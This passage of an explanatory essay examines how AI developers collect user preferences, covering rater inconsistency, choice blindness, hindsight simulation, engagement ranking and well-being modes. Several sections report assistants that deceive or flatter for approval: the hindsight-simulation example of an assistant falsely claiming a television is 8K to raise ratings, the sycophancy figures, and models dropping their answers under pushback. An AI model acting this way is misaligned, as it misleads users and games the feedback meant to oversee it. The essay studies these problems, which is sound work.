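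On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when almost every feature favoured the same patient. Someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their usual answer about 34% to 38% of the time, rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the usual one. On the hardest comparisons, people departed from their usual answer a little more than half as often as someone guessing would.

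Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate which features that person relied on. A person's models were less similar when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). In 147 cases both the repeated answers and the models were relatively stable, and in 153 neither was. Neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one.

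Among people whose repeated answers were stable, the models became simpler over time. Someone might weigh all eight features at first and later look mainly at the years of life gained. She may have worked out what she cares about, in which case a developer should follow her later choices, or she may have tired of reading about eight features, in which case her earlier choices are better. Both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone may not reveal why someone changed, and that developers need to collect people's reasons as well.

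Aspiration adaptation probably doesn't explain the shift, because the participants received nothing whose quality they could get used to. Preferences can evidently shift within two weeks without such adaptation, so a developer who sees users' ratings change shouldn't assume that the users' standards have changed.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The reasons people give for their choices can also be unreliable. In choice-blindness experiments, a researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one she rejected, then asks her to explain her choice. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

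In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when the AI reply they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of replies. After some of the choices, a new page showed the reply they had picked and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it for being specific and accurate.

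The 91% probably overstates how often people failed to notice a swap. A swap counted as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not selected this reply. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some sign of awareness during the task or afterwards. Nine described the trick in a final questionnaire but had never objected to it. They may have assumed the website was faulty.

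Wu argues that people who fail to object to a swap would corrupt the training data whether or not they noticed it. But an ordinary rating platform records a choice when the rater clicks, and the experimenters swapped the choices after that. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, though it does cast doubt on the explanations people give afterwards. It also suggests that many people will defend a judgement because someone tells them it was theirs. Wu also cites an earlier experiment in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices.

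Wu then tested how much unreliable choices would harm a reward model by swapping the winner and loser at random in an existing dataset. With 10% of the pairs swapped, the smaller of two reward models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting people's choices. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain this. Suppose reply B leads by 2 points, so raters pick it 88% of the time. If 10% of choices flip at random, B wins 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 80% of the time, and the estimated lead shrinks to about 1.4. If 30% flip, B wins 65% of the time and the lead shrinks to about 0.6. B stays ahead until half the choices flip, but other rewards can easily outweigh a small lead.

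Errors in close comparisons were much more harmful. When Wu reversed the preferences in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, both reward models lost nearly all of their signal. Retests suggest that people are least consistent on such pairs. But Wu reversed all of them, whereas an undecided rater would reverse only about half.

Language models aren't necessarily steadier raters than people. Wu asked models to choose between two replies, then told them that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the 13 models with a clean version of this test, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time.

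### Stated priorities and rewarded features

A developer could ask a person what she wants in general instead of why she made a particular choice. Before their first conversation, PRISM participants scored how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in an AI's replies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares 1,396 participants' priorities on seven qualities with their ratings of 29,347 replies. It compares each reply only with others that the same person received to the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't explain the results.

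Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text features the researchers had chosen to represent the seven qualities. Someone might therefore say she cares most about factuality while her ratings mainly reward longer answers. This could mean that she doesn't know what influences her, or that the researchers measured factuality badly.

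Chen and colleagues checked this with another measure of the same qualities, which was how highly other participants had rated each model on a quality such as creativity. People who gave a quality high priority favoured replies from models that others had rated highly on it, but not replies that scored higher on the matching text feature. Whether people's choices appear to match their stated priorities therefore depends on how researchers measure the quality. The measure based on other participants' ratings describes a model's general reputation, so it can't show that a rater recognised the quality in a particular reply.

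Participants' specific requests predicted how much weight they gave to length in their ratings, but their rankings of the seven general qualities did not. Those who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who wanted longer answers gave it more. The result for shorter answers held even when the request came from an earlier conversation, which is fairly good evidence of a lasting preference, at least for something as easy to see as length.

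Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people in how they weighed several features. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate their weights well. Personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points. The gain from personalisation was small because there was too little data about each person, but a developer might take it as evidence that people have no lasting preferences of their own.

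### Agreeing with an old statement

PRISM participants also described in two to five sentences how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, some of them returned for the PRISM-X experiment, and Kirk and colleagues measured their stated preferences again. A participant who reads her old description and says it still holds gives some evidence of stability, especially as many participants had started using language models every day in the meantime, though this test is easy to pass.

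People may agree with their earlier descriptions of what they want even if their preferences have changed, because such descriptions tend to be general. PRISM participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 on average and factuality at 89, and few people would later disown a wish for helpful and factual answers. Choice blindness suggests that people may accept a statement partly because it is attributed to them. Agreement is also weak evidence that their standards have stayed the same. A participant may have wanted accurate answers in both 2023 and 2025 while becoming much stricter about what counts as accurate.

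In a stricter test, she would write a new description before seeing the old one. Researchers could also show her a stranger's description, labelled as her own. If she accepts that just as readily, her agreement with the real one means little. Her ratings are a further check, although the lasting appeal of models tuned on the 2023 ratings is better evidence about people's shared tastes than about any one person's.

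### Separating adaptation from noise

To attribute a change to adaptation, researchers need to know how much ratings change without it. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about everyday preferences, such as food and work style, rather than preferences about AI replies. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

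Li and colleagues use this 17.5% figure to set how often life events change the preferences of simulated users. But some ratings would have changed even without an event. If the same pattern appeared in, say, 10% of fortnights without an event, the events would account for only 7.5 of the 17.5 percentage points. Participants also rated 52 everyday preferences in every survey, which might allow researchers to estimate how often ratings change without an event.

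The most direct test of aspiration adaptation would be to have people rate the same AI reply before and after using a better system, and none of the retests above did this. Researchers could give a random half of 800 users a better assistant for a month while the rest keep the old one. Everyone would score the same reply at the start and end of the month. Noise and fatigue should affect both groups about equally, so a larger fall in scores among users of the better assistant would be an effect of using it.

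Such a test could work even if individual scores are very unstable. Suppose the change in a person's score has a standard deviation of 20 points. With 400 people in each group, the difference between the groups' average changes has a standard error of 20 × √(2/400), or about 1.4 points, so a real fall of 5 points would be easy to detect. With ten people in each group, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the same fall would be indistinguishable from noise.

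Even a clear fall in ratings could have other causes. Users of the better assistant might have learned that the old reply contained a mistake, so researchers should choose a reply without factual errors. To tell a higher standard from scale recalibration, researchers would also have to ask users each time what they would find acceptable.

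## Considered preference as the training signal

A developer can record approval directly and can at least try to measure affect. Considered preference is harder to observe, because users seldom choose with full information and after reflection. A developer who wants to train on it has to decide which of these conditions matter, then find an observable proxy for the choice users would make under them.

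### True and manifest preferences

In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, the economist John Harsanyi drew the usual contrast between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are those her behaviour shows, including any based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi held that social welfare should depend on true preferences, excluding antisocial ones such as those based on malice or envy.

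His definition requires information, reflection and freedom from pressure, and the user with the angry message could meet any two of these conditions without the third. She might be calm and thoughtful but not know that her sister has just lost her job. She might be calm and know about the job, but not have considered that they will be sharing a house at Christmas. Or she might know both facts and have thought them through, but still be furious or have her husband urging her to press send.

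Each fault needs its own remedy, because a cooling-off period won't help a user who has the wrong facts, and correct information may not help one who is too angry to weigh it. A user needs only a fair idea of the likely consequences. Complete information is too much to ask, since no adviser could have known that evening how the sister would react.

### Welfare from choices alone

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to assess welfare without looking for true preferences. Their method uses only a person's choices, including those that contradict each other. Option x counts as better than option y if she never chooses y when x is available, regardless of her mood, the order of the options or similar circumstances.

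Suppose the user compares replies on several evenings. She picks the supportive reply when she is angry and the cautious one when she is calm, and she never picks a reply that mocks her. The supportive and cautious replies are then both better than the mocking one, but neither is better than the other.

Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard a choice if there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If anger made the user skip half of the cautious reply, the analyst would discard the choices she made while angry and rank the cautious reply first. Anger alone wouldn't justify this, because an angry person may understand both replies.

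A developer could follow this approach by training only on comparisons that come out the same way in every condition. The developer would not have to claim to know what users really want, but would lose most of the cases in which approval and considered preference conflict. The training data would also still include the choices of Nadia, the user who stopped wanting reliable sources, because she now does without them in every mood.

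### Doubts about the reflective self

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected in 2016 to the idea of correcting people's choices to reveal what they truly prefer. In their view, economists who do this picture a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's consistent preferences. Psychology gives little reason to believe such an agent exists. A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. She knows what both taste like and makes no error of reasoning either time, so her choices conflict even though there is no mistake to correct.

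Users may prefer whichever tone they read first, so the same person might favor a blunt reply or a gentle one depending on the order in which she sees them.

The objection is strong against Harsanyi's complete set of true preferences, but a developer does not need such a set. If a user praises an answer because she thinks its source is real, and withdraws the praise on learning that the assistant invented it, her second judgement is a better guide than her first. This claim does not require a hidden rational agent. If her corrected judgements still change with the order in which she sees the replies, the developer can record a tie. Ties may be common, because raters often contradict themselves.

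Reflection may also create a preference instead of uncovering one. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make this one of the three basic assumptions of *Constructive Alignment*. A preference formed this way can still be the user's own, but the developer's procedure has helped produce it, so it would be sensible to try at least two procedures and see whether the results match.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think, as Elster does, that informed preferences deal with learning but not with adaptation. For example, Nadia could learn every fact about medical sources, think calmly and in private, and still not care about having sources.

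One reply is that being informed should include experience, such as a month with reliable sources, as well as facts. This fails if Nadia gets used to whatever she is given. A developer could also ask what she would want for her daughter, who needs to know the safe dose of a medicine. If Nadia wants sources for her daughter, she has probably lowered her expectations only for herself. If she doesn't, the developer needs a reason other than her considered preference to provide sources.

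### Judging advice after its consequences

Information is the easiest condition to improve, because before asking for a rating a developer can wait until the user knows what happened or show her what will probably happen. *RLHS: Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach.

Liang and colleagues start from the premise that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how things will turn out, and the adviser can influence the guess. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three in the shop has it. They score a purchase at −1 if it lacks what the customer needs and 0 if she buys nothing. If it has what she needs, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so it is at most 1.

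If the assistant falsely claims that the cheapest set is 8K and the customer is 90% sure this is true, she expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the assistant tells the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0, so the lie gets the higher rating if she rates immediately. If she rates after the television arrives, the lie scores −1 and the truth still scores 0.

The training procedure has five steps.

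1. A language model plays a customer who needs a certain feature. The assistant can see the features of three products and the customer can't.
2. The customer questions the assistant, reasons about the answers, and buys one product or none.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, reveals the outcome, such as whether the television is 8K.
4. An evaluator compares two of these shopping trips, including their outcomes, and picks the better one.
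5. The developer trains the assistant on 10,000 such comparisons, either through a reward model or directly.

The world model predicts without access to what the assistant said. It may be wrong about televisions, but the assistant can't make it more wrong by exaggerating, and so gets no extra reward for doing so.

In the simulations, training on immediate judgements raised the customers' satisfaction while their actual scores fell below zero. Training on hindsight raised both. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two assistants. Participants received a requirement, asked about products from a fixed menu of questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers could return the item.

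| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first row would have seen no real difference between the assistants. People's first ratings were correlated with how well they had actually done only when they used the assistant trained on hindsight. Honest advice seems to make even immediate ratings more informative.

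This is good evidence about information but little evidence about the other conditions. The researchers told participants what they needed, so participants didn't have to reflect on what they wanted, and their standards had no time to change. Language models supplied all the training feedback. The improvement was much smaller for flattery than for false product claims. On one benchmark's measure of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate judgements 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

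Simulation does have an advantage over waiting, because the user's standard can change during the wait. A rater can read about the likely consequences within minutes and judge them by the standard she has now.

Simulation can also reduce the influence of luck. Suppose the sister would apologise on one evening in five after receiving the angry message. The user would rate sending it +5 on that evening and −5 on the other four, an average of −3, and would rate waiting +1 every time. A single real outcome would mislead the developer one time in five, but the average over many simulated evenings favours waiting.

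Predicting how the sister will react is the hard part. A television's resolution is a fixed fact, but a family quarrel can take months to play out. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture such long chains of cause and effect.

### Asking people what they want to see

Social media companies face a similar choice of signal. Many rank posts by engagement, predicting whether a user will click, reply or linger. They could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches on Twitter, now X.

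In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users saw all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

Overall, users gave slightly higher ratings to the posts that the engagement ranking picked, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political posts expressed much more anger, and the ranking as a whole also favoured posts hostile to the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, people spent time on things they said they didn't want.

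The researchers then built a third timeline by scoring each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no" and keeping each user's top ten. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such attacks, hostility fell a great deal and users did not see more posts from their own side.

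This kind of question differs usefully from a thumbs-up because it concerns what a person wants to keep receiving. Someone can enjoy an angry post and still say no to more of them. But the question doesn't require much reflection, particularly when users answer it for some twenty posts in a row. People also can't ask for what they haven't seen. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

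Users also tire of answering surveys. Most platforms have few survey answers and a great deal of behavioural data, so the temptation to infer what people want from what they do is strong.

### Impulsive and reflective selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why this inference goes wrong even for a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

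In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self still wants more after each item with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to stay.

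For example, suppose an item is worth 2 while the user still wants to read and 0 afterwards, and the time it takes is always worth 1. On average she reads 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, each with a net value of 1, then p/(1 − p) that she doesn't, each with a net value of −1.

| Version of the app | q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
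| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More useful | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The more useful version and the more gripping one both lengthen the average visit from six items to nine, but only the more useful one benefits the user. In the last version, a visit would last 14 items and leave her worse off, so her reflective self stops opening the app. A company that measured only visit length would have seen steady progress until she quit.

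A company needs further data, such as a small survey or a record of whether people return, to tell the versions apart. In this model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so returning is better evidence of value than staying.

However, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, an assumption that Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject. Someone who impulsively stays up late talking to friends may be making the right choice. The reflective self also compares the app with whatever else is available. If the user's evenings become emptier and her time is worth only 0.5, a visit to the most gripping version has a net value of 5 × 1.5 − 9 × 0.5 = 3, and she starts opening it again. She returns because she has fewer alternatives, not because the app has improved, and the company could easily mistake her return for satisfaction.

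### The angry message under each method

The table applies each method to the user who asked whether to send her sister the angry message. In each case she first received the supportive reply.

| Method | What the developer collects | What it would probably record | Main cost | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up after a week | Her opinion once she knows what happened | She prefers the cautious reply, since the sisters aren't speaking | Delay, and many users never answer | An unlikely apology would reverse the result |
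| Simulated hindsight | Her choice between both replies and their likely outcomes | She prefers the cautious reply, if most simulated sisters take offence | A model of how people react | The model knows the sister only from an angry account |
| Survey | Whether she wants more replies like this one | Yes that evening, perhaps no once she is calm | Interruptions | She may never have seen a good cautious reply |
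| Two-selves model | How long she talks and whether she returns | A strong pull but little value, if she stays away afterwards | Linked records of many visits | She may stay away because she has nothing to ask |
| Choices in every mood | Repeated comparisons, angry and calm | No ranking of the two replies | Many comparisons per user | It gives no guidance when moods conflict |

These methods improve on a thumbs-up mainly because they collect the user's judgement at a better time or with better facts. They do much less to correct a standard that has already adapted. If the user has heard only agreement from assistants for three years, then a week later, when she knows that she and her sister aren't speaking, she may blame her sister and still approve of the reply, much as many Claude users kept false beliefs that had lost them money or friends. In a survey, she would ask for more of the same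 support.

Simulated hindsight does slightly better here because it shows her the cautious reply, which she may not have known to ask for, and what might have followed from it. She could still reject that reply, and the developer would then have to decide whether her considered preference is the right target.

### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train an AI system to meet the standards appropriate to its role, instead of targeting preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the relevant standard is the ideal of a good assistant.

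They argue that developers already do something close to this. When raters compare two replies for helpfulness or honesty, they are usually judging how well each reply meets a standard the developer has described, not which one they would enjoy receiving. On this view, ratings are evidence about the standard, and a rater can give a high score to an answer she wouldn't want herself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't pretend to be certain about what the user wants. It helps with hard choices without claiming to know which option is best, allows for the user's values to change, and takes other people into account. In one of their examples, which fits the angry message well, someone wants to do harm out of anger, and the assistant might try to dissuade her from acting against her better nature. Such an assistant could therefore give the cautious reply without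 first working out what this user would prefer on reflection.

Norms are also a reason to give Nadia her sources. If a good medical adviser supports claims about doses with reliable evidence, the assistant should too, even if Nadia has come to expect less.

But norms can adapt too. If most people get used to assistants that don't cite sources, the standard they negotiate may not mention sources. Raters also have to apply the norm, and what they consider a helpful answer may depend on the answers they have been getting. A written standard with fixed examples would probably drift more slowly than one user's expectations, because people have to decide openly to change it.

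It also matters who takes part in the negotiation. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) gives the example of a hospital where nurses may have learned to focus on holistic care and doctors on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could then hide a difference that the assistant ought to respect. Li also warns that negotiating norms burdens the communities involved, and that those with weaker institutions may get worse results. People in these communities are often the most likely to have adapted their preferences to having little.

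### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran keep preferences as the training signal but argue that a person has more than one set of them. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and general values. The user with the angry message wants relief, has the goal of getting an apology, thinks of herself as a loyal sister, and values her family. Sending the message satisfies her want for relief but probably works against the other three.

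Since these layers change over time and an assistant inevitably affects them, Kanwal and Tran want developers to limit that influence. A system would pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

- It should not set her wants, goals and values against each other.
- She should endorse the result when she looks back on it.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
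- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The requirement that the user endorse the result comes closest to considered preference. Kanwal and Tran measure how dissatisfied she is with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she has at the end, and require this dissatisfaction to stay below a set limit. On its own, this requirement has the same fault as the "final reward" objective that Carroll and colleagues examined, because an assistant can meet it by persuading the user to expect very little.

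The limit on influence is meant to prevent this. It caps how far the user's preferences can move from those she would have had under some baseline, such as no assistant or, in education, a human tutor. If the limit in the moving-standard model were half a point, an assistant could not lower a user's standard from 6 to 5. But if the baseline is no assistant, good service that raises her standard from 5 to 8 would exceed the limit by even more. With competent service as the baseline, the limit would allow the rise but not the fall, though someone has to decide what counts as competent.

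Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences already reflect harm, such as discrimination or addiction. Nadia's case is milder but similar, since leaving her preferences alone would leave her without sources. Kanwal and Tran also don't specify how to measure a change in preferences or how large the limits should be, and they have not tested their proposal on users.

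### An opt-in mode for well-being

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in to this mode, and could also choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them, or a "coach" that challenges them when it matters. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising, where people can judge a result at once.

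A user can record a considered preference by choosing the assistant's role in advance. If she asked for a coach on a quiet Sunday, the assistant would have some authority to question an angry message on Thursday night. It would also have to give a brief reason tied to her goals, and she could overrule it.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal for this mode. The first needs the fewest resources and scores features of a single reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict anything that matters. The second needs more resources and uses a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out. The third needs the most and compares whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report days or weeks later.

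The proposal is to use opt-in follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Its examples of existing measures include the Satisfaction with Life Scale. This is an odd choice for a proposal that cites habituation as a reason to distrust short-term gains, because people's ratings of their life satisfaction change with their standards. An assistant that encouraged users to settle for less might score well on it. Lowering a user's expectations would have less effect on her answers to more specific questions, such as whether she is speaking to her sister again.

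People who ask such an assistant for help with a message may not want a lecture, and they will use another one if it feels intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. They respond that nobody has to use the mode, that users can switch it off, and that the assistant should explain its disagreements without moralising. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, so opting in doesn't remove every concern about paternalism.

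This answers the charge of intrusion fairly well, but users who have grown used to agreement have little reason to ask for a coach, and those who do ask may already take criticism well. A developer could offer everyone a week's trial of the coach and then ask which mode they want to keep. People would then choose with some experience of both, although a week may be too short for them to stop resenting the coach and notice whether its advice was any good.
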